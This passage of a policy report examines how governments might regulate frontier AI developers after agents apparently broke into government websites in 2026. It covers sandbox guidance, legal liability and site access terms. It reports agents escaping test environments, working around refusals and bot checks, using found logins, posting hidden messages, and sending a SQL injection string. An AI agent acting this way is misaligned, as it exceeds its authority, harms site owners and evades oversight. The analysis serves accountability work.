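| Independent evaluation | Companies must allow it | How much access evaluators get to models and commercial secrets |
| Incident notification | It will be mandatory | Which incidents count, and how quickly companies must report them |
| Protection for companies that report | The government will explore it | Whether to offer it, and on what terms |
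| Criminal offences | The government will consider them | Whether to create any |

Much of the law's effect will depend on how it defines a frontier company. The government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which is too vague to tell a company whether it must comply. Piper Alderman mentions computing power, capability and revenue as possible tests. Revenue would be easy to measure, but a revenue test could miss a small company with a dangerous model. A capability test would measure the risk more directly, but someone would have to evaluate a model to find out whether the law required an evaluation.

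The timetable for Australia's bill has slipped. In September, Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said the government wanted to introduce it by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report relaying ABC News. By November, the government planned to introduce the bill in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny. In *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, expected draft laws early in 2027.

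The parliamentary committee's final report, published in late November, makes 46 recommendations. It supports incident reporting deadlines, active monitoring of risks, and independent evaluation and auditing, but it does not change the law.

### American guidance on test environments

The United States has responded to the same incidents with technical advice. On 16 October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) issued joint guidance on the environments in which developers test frontier models. Engineers call these environments sandboxes because they are supposed to let a program run without affecting anything outside them.

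Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing these tests. The agencies ask developers to build technical barriers into the test environment and to use outside tools to check that a model does not gain access it should not have. They want security at each layer around the model, including the harness, the host computer and the network, so that one failure does not give an agent a route to the internet. They also ask developers to search for hidden communication between agents and for anything an agent has left behind that would let it regain access.

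Under the guidance, developers should also have policies on when to take a model or a test offline, and senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project after hearing about the risks. This would make it harder for a company to leave the choice to a junior engineer whose main job is to finish the run.

The agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model under test. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this because the tests produce so much data. AI monitors are probably unavoidable at that volume, but a monitor built on a similar model may share the agent's blind spots, and a company that tests only the agent will not discover them. The guidance therefore recommends that both people and AI systems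 attack the controls before the company uses them.

Developers should also let independent auditors assess their controls and monitoring. A company that checks its own environment may repeat the mistaken assumption that left a gap in it, and it has a commercial reason to keep training. Some critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established security firms. Those firms know more about investigating intrusions but may know less about how models behave, so an audit could reasonably use both kinds of organisation.

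The American agencies' guidance describes good practice in some detail, but it is voluntary and carries no penalty for developers that ignore it. Australia plans to compel developers but has not yet settled the details. It could borrow from the American text when it defines adequate security controls.

Stronger sandboxes would not have been enough in the Medicare case. PM&C describes the agent's job as an "internet research task", which would have been impossible in a sealed environment. OpenAI could have supplied saved copies of public pages, which would have made the task less realistic, or allowed ordinary page requests and blocked everything else. If it wanted the agent to use live sites freely, it needed a person or an automated system ready to stop the run when the agent began to work around a refusal.

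### Reach over foreign companies

Australia has about 28 million people and is trying to regulate companies that mostly train their models elsewhere. Its regulator could not enter a foreign data centre and demand the logs on its own authority. The planned obligations would apply only to companies that want to operate in Australia, but a developer's agent could break into an Australian website even if the developer had no office or customers there.

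The government has leverage because the biggest developers want Australian customers. Australia has used this leverage on foreign technology companies before. It appointed an eSafety Commissioner in 2015, and since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. In November 2026 parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law for online services, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover, according to ASPI. That law does not take effect until late 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the larger fines will work.

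Checking a laboratory abroad is harder than fining a company for what it does to Australian users. The parliamentary committee suggests that developers training offshore could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia could then presumably rely on an institute closer to the laboratory, if that institute had access and agreed to share its findings. After an incident, the government may also be able to get evidence through ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. ASIO told a parliamentary committee that existing law lets it seek international orders on national security grounds that may give access to data from overseas AI companies.

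These answers work for OpenAI and its main American competitors. They don't cover a developer that has no business in Australia, or one that publishes a model for anyone to download and run. Expelling a major developer would also hurt Australia, whose agencies and businesses want access to the best models and briefly lost it in June, so fines are a more believable threat.

### Penalties and investment

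Heavy penalties, or even the prospect of criminal ones, could persuade AI companies to build their data centres and research offices in another country, especially if the two countries are otherwise similar. The Australian government wants this investment, and the rapid review recommends encouraging it. When the government chose lighter regulation in December 2025, supporters praised the emphasis on innovation and economic opportunity, according to IDM.

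The government answers that the obligations will build trust and so attract investment (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). It has offered no evidence for this, and the effect could go either way. A better reply is that the obligations would depend on whether a company operates in Australia, not on where it puts its computers. A developer that moved a planned data centre abroad but kept selling to Australians would still have to comply, so it would gain little by moving. This reply fails if the final law puts extra burdens on companies that train models locally, and the committee has proposed that those companies disclose the data they use.

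Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Setting fines as a share of global turnover would partly address his concern, because the fine would grow with the company, whereas a fixed maximum could ruin a small developer and be trivial for OpenAI.

The government could also reduce the risk to investment by settling the details quickly. A company can plan more easily for a known reporting deadline and maximum fine than for "significant penalties" under a definition that may or may not include it.

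### The agency's own open door

Blaming developers might let agencies and their ministers avoid answering for their own security failures. OpenAI's agent got in through a flaw in an old government website, and Services Australia did not find the flaw or notice the agent. The Australian National Audit Office had earlier found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial.

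However, a duty on developers does not have to replace the agency's duty. A homeowner should lock the door, but a visitor who finds it unlocked still should not go in. Similarly, the law can hold an agency responsible for failing to secure its systems and a developer responsible when its agent enters them without permission.

Governments also need both duties because they cover different dangers. Rules for developers will not stop criminals from using offensive frameworks such as those CISA found in its November investigation, since the criminals already intend to break the law. Only better-defended systems help against them. But if Services Australia had repaired its portal in May, OpenAI's agent might have moved on to another site with a similar flaw, and the company would have had no added reason to monitor it.

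The objection is stronger when applied to consequences. Under the Australian plan, a developer that neglects its obligations could face large fines, while a department that neglects the Essential Eight faces a critical report. Fining a department would mostly move public money within government, so the government needs another way to show that it is accountable. It could publish the review's findings without the sensitive technical details and set deadlines for each agency to take unnecessary systems off the internet.

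## The view that most contact by agents is not an attack

Governments publish statistics, forms and official records for people to read, and some people now use agents to read them. On this view, an agent that fetches a table from a public website is an ordinary visitor. Officials should deal with the few agents that misbehave and leave the rest alone, and legislators should not write new laws as if every agent were an intruder.

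### How much of the traffic is harmless

OpenAI has an interest in describing most of its agents' activity as routine research on authoritative public sites, but several of the agencies concerned also reported no harm. Hindustan Times reports that the SEC was not aware of any unauthorised access to non-public information. The Commerce Department said that the Census Bureau data was publicly available and included nothing private. That statement is more reassuring than some versions of OpenAI's account. Chicago officials described a similar visit to a city website, with no indication that the agent had reached anything sensitive.

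Independent counts support this view. Cable and colleagues found about 30,000 scans on urlquery.net from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. They identified three attempts in that period to hack public data providers: the University of New Mexico, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At Library and Archives Canada, attempted attacks made up 1.4 per cent of recorded requests. These samples may overstate the share of attacks because they cover only agents that sent requests through an outside service. They would not include an agent that opened a public page directly and found its answer there.

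A department that blocked every automated visitor would also block people who have good reasons to use an agent. Someone who reads English poorly, or who cannot easily use a keyboard, may rely on an agent to find the right benefit form. If the official site blocks the agent, the agent may get its answer from an out-of-date copy elsewhere.

Treating every agent as a suspect would also waste security teams' time. Suppose agents visit a department's website 10,000 times a day and one of those visits is an attack. Staff who investigated every visit would have 10,000 cases a day. A filter that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the harmless visits would still give them about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice an email about a real break-in, and a long queue of harmless events would make such delays more likely.

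### How a public site can set terms for agents

An agency can keep its site open to agents and still set conditions. Site owners have several ways to set them, most of them older than AI agents, but only some stop a visitor that ignores the conditions.

A **usage policy** is a page where the owner states what visitors may do, such as how much they may copy. It gives the agency grounds for a complaint, but the server does not enforce it. An agent that arrives from a search result may never load the page.

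Website owners can use a file called **robots.txt**, kept at a standard address on the site, to list the parts that automated programs should avoid. They can also set different rules for programs named in the file. Reputable search engines read the file before they collect pages, but compliance is voluntary, and a program can give a false name. It is also debatable whether the file should apply to an agent doing a task for one person, since such an agent in some ways resembles a web browser more than a search engine.

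A server with a **rate limit** counts the requests from each internet address or account and refuses any above a set number. A limit of 60 a minute would not affect an agent looking up eight figures, but the 200,000 requests to the US Education Department's site would have taken more than two days from a single address. Spread over 100 addresses, they would have taken about 33 minutes. The requests came through a Portuguese web archive, so limiting the archive's address would also have affected anyone else using it to save the department's pages. Rate limits also can't stop an attack that needs only one request.

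Some agencies offer **accounts for automated access**. Each registered user gets a key, similar to a long password, that their program sends with every request. The agency can set a quota for each key, contact its holder and cancel the key if it is misused. But a key doesn't prove who is using it, so a stranger who finds one can act in its holder's name. The agency must also decide whether an agent may register by itself, as some models tried to do at the Environmental Protection Agency.

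A **published data interface** gives programs a documented way to request data without working through pages designed for people. Agents can still ignore the interface, but it removes much of their reason to try anything else. The Education Department's system, for example, used code numbers for the year, the measure and the state. Cable and colleagues found that agents often tried numbers in order until they found the one for 2017–18. An easily found list of codes would have made much of that guessing unnecessary.

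Signed requests let a site check which company's agent sent them. The company publishes a public cryptographic key and keeps a matching private key, which the agent's software uses to sign each request. The site checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who controls the company's private key and that nobody has altered the signed parts. This is much better evidence of who sent a request than the "oai" tag on some of the Education Department requests.

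However, a signature does not show what the agent will do next, and a missing one does not prove bad intent. A developer may not sign its test traffic, and anyone can run a downloadable model without signing. An agent that went through a web archive would also normally lose its signature, because the archive sends its own request.

The table follows an agent that wants a table of school counsellors by state from an education department's website.

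| Measure | If the agent follows the terms | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | It reads the limit on copying and takes one table | It copies the whole site, and the agency can only complain |
| robots.txt | It avoids the search tool, which the file closes to programs, and opens the published table | It uses the search tool, and the server answers |
| Rate limit | It gets the table well within the limit | The server cuts it off, unless it uses many addresses |
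| Account for automated access | It sends a key issued to its user and gets the table | It gets nothing without a key, but a stolen one works |
| Published data interface | It looks up the codes and requests only the figures it needs | It guesses codes or probes other parts of the site |
| Signed requests | The site recognises the company and allows a higher rate | It sends no signature, and the site can slow it down or refuse it |

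A department could combine these measures by letting anyone fetch tables slowly, allowing agents that register or sign their requests to go faster, and keeping a telephone number for each company whose signatures it accepts. If OpenAI had signed its test agents' requests in June, Services Australia could have used its own logs to trace the Medicare visit to the company, but only after noticing that something was wrong.

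### The White House accord

The US administration prefers cooperation with AI companies to binding limits on them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, made it national policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on protecting computer systems. The summer's incidents did not change that preference. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

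He was speaking on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, although the government might later turn it into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

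Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The first is technical controls inside the company, which is to monitor its models during training and after release and make sure they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

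These commitments are relevant to government websites because they cover training, when several of the known incidents took place. They also show that even a government opposed to binding limits wants developers to prevent this behaviour. But the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so one company's audit could be much weaker than another's. The reports go to the company's board, which may have reasons not to tell an agency that an agent has been on the agency's website.

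A voluntary agreement can be made faster than a law. The accord came six days after the Australian Prime Minister announced the Medicare break-in, while Australia does not expect to introduce its bill until 2027. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard more easily if it turns out to measure the wrong thing, which is likely because researchers still disagree about why agents behave this way.

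The follow-up has been slower. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, among others. On 3 December, more than two months after the signing, officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then.

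None of those deadlines had arrived by early December, so there was no evidence yet that the accord had made test agents safer. A company that misses one would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but no penalty under the accord.

Companies must still follow existing rules even if a government opposes new ones. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, including those against companies that act unlawfully. The task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

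### The case against Australia's plans

Opponents of Australia's planned law can point out that Deputy Prime Minister Marles called the impact of the Medicare break-in "relatively minor", while the planned powers would extend far beyond visits to government websites, to every stage of a frontier model's development. A government that gains such powers after a small incident is unlikely to give them up if no larger one follows. The government has also made this criticism harder to answer by withholding the rapid review's findings.

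The small amount of damage is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because another agent pursuing a research question in the same way might reach a system that holds patients' records. A near miss can justify a new rule, but the rule should address the danger that the near miss revealed. The Medicare case supports controls on how developers connect test agents to the internet much more strongly than, say, a general power to inspect every frontier model.

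### Where routine reading ends

Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, said that OpenAI's agents had used "an array of gray-area tactics" on government websites, according to Hindustan Times. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports that some of the activity Transluce found involved getting past protections against automated visitors. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that agents also used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communications, which "did not amount to hacking". The websites' owners never agreed to carry those messages, and someone still has to remove them.

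This conduct is a serious problem for the case for restraint, which relies on owners being able to set terms and recognise visitors. An agent that goes through a web archive hides where it came from, and one that defeats a check for automated visitors has ignored about the clearest refusal a public website can give. It is also less reassuring at this scale that most contact is not an attack. OpenAI was searching billions of runs, so misconduct in one run in a million would still mean thousands of cases.

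In the Census Bureau case, an agent used login details it had found online. If the data was public, as the Commerce Department said, this exposed no secrets. But the same behaviour would be dangerous with a login that opened private files, so judging the case only by what the agent obtained misses most of the risk.

Some politicians who favour light regulation still see such incidents as a problem. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of the AI caucus in Congress, called them "another example of a loss of human control", according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. He proposed training models to follow human standards of behaviour, which would not require agencies to treat every agent as hostile.

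A practical line between reading and attack is the point where an agent acts to get around a limit the owner has set. An agent that opens many pages, or asks again after a timeout, is still reading. It crosses the line if it uses another person's login, disguises the source of a request after a refusal, or sends commands to a database. Whether such conduct is also unlawful is a separate question.

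The requests to the Education Department show how quickly an agent can cross this line. The agents first entered 0, -1, 99 and 999 in the field for a state's code number. These could have been clumsy guesses. They then entered "1,2", perhaps to get two states at once. Within 40 seconds of the first guess, they entered "1 OR 1=1", which makes sense only as a database command. A badly built site would insert that text into its query, and because 1 always equals 1, the database could return the records for every state. A site that accepted only valid codes and cut off visitors after five wrong ones would have ended the visit before that request, without having to identify the visitor as an agent.

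Attempts to get past checks for automated visitors are harder to judge. An agency may install such a check to keep out spam without considering the citizen whose agent needs a single table of data. If the site gives agents no permitted way to get that data, a helpful agent that keeps trying may look much like a hostile one. The agency has a much better reason to block an agent and contact its operator when the agent ignores a documented interface and works around the check.

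## Whether an agent nobody told to attack is a security threat, and whether the law reaches it

People who disagree about whether OpenAI's agent was a threat to Australia often mean different things by the word. In the narrow sense, a threat is someone who wants to do harm and can. One definition, in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, is "the capability and intent of an adversary" to damage critical assets, and security analysts often add opportunity. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had the capability, and a flaw in the portal gave it the opportunity. But there is no public evidence that anyone wanted to harm the portal, so in this sense there was no threat.

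NIST, the American standards institute, defines a threat much more broadly in SP 800-30, its guide to risk assessment. The definition, as given in NIST's glossary, covers "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. A clerk who emails a file to the wrong address is a threat in this sense, and so was the agent. The glossary's definition of a *threat source* covers both deliberate exploitation and a situation that "may accidentally trigger a vulnerability".

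The NIST guide sorts threat sources into four types: adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. The Medicare agent fits none of them neatly. It looked for a way into the server behind the portal, as an adversary would, but nobody had told it to. Rolling Thunder Security's summary, *NIST SP 800-30 Rev. 1*, describes accidental threats as authorised users causing harm unintentionally, but the agent was not an authorised user of that server. The summary describes structural threats as failures of equipment, controls or software, and the agent had not broken down.

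*Threat Source and Event Identification*, from The Art of Service, explains that assessors rate adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting. An assessor who treats an agent nobody told to attack as an adversary will score its intent at or near zero and may dismiss it. One who treats it as an accident may forget that, unlike a flood or a failed disk, it will try another route after a refusal. It would be safer to record the cause as accidental and plan for the capability of a skilled intruder.

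### What each meaning would have an agency do

Suppose Services Australia had assessed the risk to its Medicare statistics portal in May 2026. An assessor using the narrow meaning would have asked who wanted to break into the site. Few people would, because its statistics are already public, so the portal would have ranked low on the list for repair. An assessor using the broad meaning would have asked what might go wrong there. Research agents look for official statistics, and an old website is more likely to have unrepaired flaws, so the portal would have ranked higher. The narrow meaning is therefore most misleading for dull sites full of public data, the kind that agents visited most often in 2026.

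The two meanings of "threat" also suggest different responses to a break-in. If a threat needs an adversary, investigators will want to know who was responsible and what that person plans next, while if any harmful event counts, they will close the flaw and check for damage. An agency needs to do both, but it should not wait to learn the motive before making repairs. Motive matters more afterwards, because a criminal may hide, come back or sell the access to someone else, whereas if the agent's developer didn't intend the attack, the agency can telephone and ask it to stop the run.

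The Australian Signals Directorate has used the word "threat" in two senses. In September it saw no indication that the activity was "a broader threat or malicious targeting against Australia", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. Its October annual report said that "new threats have emerged from the unintended actions of AI agents", as The Straits Times reported. The statements are compatible because "threat" meant a hostile campaign in September and included unintended harm in October. But someone who read only the September statement might think the agency had no remaining concern.

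### How often agents cross limits unasked

A rogue agent may have no hostile purpose and "simply pursue its assigned goal using methods that exceed its authorized scope", in the words of the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). There is good evidence that this happens, but much less evidence about how often it does.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has documented agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* Days after the Institute published its report, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Her statement is credible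 because it went against OpenAI's commercial interest in releasing the model.

Most of the incidents that developers have disclosed happened during tests of hacking ability. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes the July test in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and cut them off from the internet except for one link through another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software, reached the internet, and carried out about 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in under two days. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations after a mistake left test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, so the models may have treated the real organisations as part of the exercise.

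In these tests, someone had asked the agents to hack, but not to hack those targets. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about agents with ordinary jobs than the Medicare case, where OpenAI had asked a research question.

A rate from a laboratory test can also mislead, because testers often design tasks to elicit misbehavior. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5 of 100 test runs in which the permitted route is blocked. If only one real task in 1,000 runs into such a block, the agent would break the rule in about 5 of every 100,000 real tasks. Safeguards that stopped nine of every ten attempts would reduce that to 5 in a million. To estimate its own risk, an agency would therefore need to know how often its tasks are blocked and what share of attempts its safeguards stop, as well as the test result. The estimate could still be too low, since the joint guidance of May 2026 warned that agents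 may behave differently during evaluation.

Simulated tests are still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and they can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone outside the laboratory encounters it. Tests without safeguards are weak evidence of how often a company's public product would misbehave. They are much more relevant to the risk from developers' own test agents, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal also lacked the usual safeguards.

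### What prosecutors would have to prove

Both countries have computer-crime laws that could in principle apply to the Medicare break-in. The main US one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. For Australia, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age pointed to the offence of "unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data" in the national Criminal Code. The table lists the elements of that offence and of the CFAA's offence of obtaining information.

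| Element | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Accessing a protected computer and obtaining information | Causing access to, or modification of, restricted data |
| Intent | The person accesses the computer intentionally | The person intends to cause the access or modification |
| Permission | The person has no authorisation, or exceeds it | The access is unauthorised, and the person knows it |
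| What the law protects | Almost any computer connected to the internet, including some abroad | Data held in a computer behind an access control system |

### Who accessed the portal

The closest American ruling comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser has an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued after telling Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, lifted an order against Perplexity.

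The court's decision depended on how the assistant worked, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. The user's browser communicated with Amazon. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received directions back, but those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). The court limited its ruling to the facts before it, and in September it left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

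The reasoning that helped Perplexity could hurt OpenAI. If an agent is only a tool, then whoever used it accessed the Medicare portal. In June no customer was using the agent; OpenAI set the task and ran it. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that no employee chose the portal. But a search engine company doesn't choose each page its software collects either, and it would be odd to say that the company had not visited those pages.

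Australian law makes causation easier to prove. Under the Criminal Code, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. Training the agent, giving it the question and connecting it to the internet would probably be enough.

### Who intended it

OpenAI meant its agent to visit websites. It says it did not mean the agent to break into one, and nothing public contradicts that. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies were trying to do this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026)

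Company law does not cover the break-in either, because an American company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. If a human employee had broken into the portal to finish an assignment, prosecutors could have used that person's intent against OpenAI. An agent has no intent that the law recognises, and the staff who set the task apparently did not know about the break-in until August.

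Cohen and colleagues see a possible way round this in a CFAA provision on recklessness. They argue that a company could face charges if it ran a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional. The damage in June was also slight, since the agent is known to have added only a small test file.

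The same law firm cites the case of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although the program spread without further direction from him. But Morris had written his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI had asked for facts about medical spending. The precedent is closer to OpenAI's July test of its models' ability to hack.

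*Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, a post on a programmer's blog (mortoray, 2026), goes further and argues that the hacks are a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices and that this establishes criminal intent. Dana McKay of RMIT University told Information Age that the word "misaligned" was disingenuous because the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles".

They are right that training for persistence makes such behaviour more likely, but foreseeing that something might happen usually supports a charge of negligence or recklessness, not one that requires intent. Australian law does treat people as intending a result if they are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. To use that rule, prosecutors would need evidence that someone at OpenAI knew, before the Medicare break-in, that the agents would break into websites.

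The company itself might also be liable under Australia's Criminal Code. A court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, or that failed to maintain a culture of compliance. Prosecutors have rarely relied on this rule. It would matter if internal messages showed that staff had watched agents get around refusals and let them continue, but no such messages are public.

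### What was unauthorised

The Medicare portal was open to everyone, which gives OpenAI another possible defence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent used no private account or password, and made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. A defence lawyer could argue that a site without a login authorises any request its server answers.

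This argument is weak in American law. National Law Review explains that the Supreme Court has described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it. Permission to use a public page does not include permission to read the program files behind it. Prime Minister Albanese also said that the portal had refused the agent. The wording of those refusals would matter in court, because an error message about a badly worded query is not a prohibition.

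The defence is stronger in Australia, where the offence covers only data behind an access control system. Files behind a login would clearly qualify, but if the internal files were hidden only because no public page displayed them, a court would have to decide whether the server's ordinary settings counted as access control. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company knew the access was unauthorised, when it apparently did not know about the access at all.

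In the Census Bureau case, the agent used somebody else's login details, so the lack of permission is clearer, although the information was harmless. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that using an authorised account for an improper purpose is not in itself a crime under the CFAA, as Lawfare notes. That ruling would not obviously help an agent that used an account it had found.

### Why there was no investigation

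In September, Deputy Prime Minister Marles said the Medicare break-in raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the government's taskforce was to consider referring the matter to police, according to ITPro. The Insider reported that government sources already thought a breach of Australian law was unlikely.

The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had begun no investigation or prosecution because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a Head Topics story compiled partly by AI from other outlets' reports. The story also states that the agent broke no current law, but the police answer doesn't support that, since the police had not examined the question.

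Services Australia was the obvious body to report any crime, but a spokesperson declined to tell Information Age whether it would pursue the matter with police. According to Information Age, reporters asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The government may have doubted that a prosecution would succeed, or wanted to keep OpenAI's cooperation. Australia plans to reform the law in response to the case, but nobody has tested the existing law on it.

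American law enforcement has also concentrated on people with criminal aims. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue those who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it could not punish people who built something lawful that a criminal later altered, according to the Los Angeles Times. Neither description covers a developer whose own unaltered agent breaks into a website during a test.

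President Trump's executive order of 2 June directs the Attorney General to prioritize computer-crime cases involving AI. An order can change which cases prosecutors take up, but only Congress can remove an intent requirement from a statute. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

### The "failure to prevent" offence

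Australia's rapid review proposed a way around the problem of intent. Its eighth recommendation asks the Attorney-General's Department to work with the federal police, Home Affairs and other agencies to consider criminal law reforms. One option is criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the planned AI regulations. The government could also, or instead, create a separate "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if an AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. The government has accepted the recommendation, which commits it to considering the offence but not to creating it.

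Some laws on corporate bribery already take this form. Prosecutors often struggled to prove that a company's directors knew about bribes paid by distant salespeople or intermediaries. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 therefore made the company guilty if someone acting for it paid a bribe to win it business, unless it could prove it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Britain later extended the approach to tax evasion and fraud, and in 2024 Australia introduced a similar offence for the bribery of foreign officials. Prosecutors would face much the same difficulty with developers, whose managers can truthfully say they did not know what an agent was doing.

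When a company fails to prevent bribery, a person has committed the bribery. An AI model cannot commit a crime, so the new law would have to define "harmful conduct". The AI researcher Toby Walsh suggested one possible test when he said, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking" (TimesLIVE, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). The law could list acts that would be crimes if a person did them on purpose, such as reading restricted files or altering a server. It would also have to set a minimum level of harm, or a single stray test file could expose a company to prosecution. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June break-in would have breached the proposed laws.

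Parliament would also have to decide whether prosecutors or the developer should bear the burden of proof. In the bribery offences, the company must prove that its procedures were adequate. The review's wording makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so prosecutors would normally have to prove it. They would then need the developer's records of how it had set up the test, which might be abroad. The bribery approach would therefore suit AI better, although it requires more of a defendant than criminal law usually does.

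### What "reasonable steps" might mean

The government has not defined the phrase, but the June case suggests some measures it likely covers. OpenAI could have restricted the agent's requests and kept a monitor ready to stop the run. It could also have assessed beforehand what an agent without the usual safeguards might do on the live internet, and searched its logs within days of the test instead of weeks later.

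To decide which precautions a company should have taken, a court would probably weigh the cost of each against the danger and look at what similar companies were doing. The American guidance on test environments, published in October, now provides a benchmark. It did not exist in June, and OpenAI could argue that an agent breaking into a website over a research question was unheard of at the time. The other side would reply that agents had been using elaborate workarounds on government sites since at least March, and that OpenAI could have found this in its own logs.

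Each new incident makes that defence harder. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that proving such an event was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a safeguard, the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. This is sensible advice, and the records would also help investigators. But if good records were enough for a defence, companies would focus on the records instead of the controls. A defence should depend on whether the controls worked in practice. For example, the law could require a company to show that it had tested them with an agent trying to escape.

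The proposal also names the company that develops the model, which may not be the one running it. For a model that anyone can download, reasonable steps might mean testing it before release and warning users about what it does after a refusal.

### Civil claims and the responsibility of states

An agency that cannot get a prosecution might still sue. The CFAA lets those who suffer damage or loss from a violation bring civil claims, but they must still prove the violation, including intent. A negligence claim avoids the need to prove intent because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Law professors told The Straits Times that civil cases were more promising than criminal ones, partly because the burden of proof is lower.

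Some lawyers would go further and make developers pay for any damage their agents cause after escaping, however careful the developers had been. The law has long treated keepers of dangerous animals this way. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked, according to the Los Angeles Times, though he hesitated to equate the models with tigers. Under this rule, known as strict liability, an agency would not have to prove what happened inside a laboratory. Developers would also get less credit for good precautions, since they would have to pay for an escape either way.

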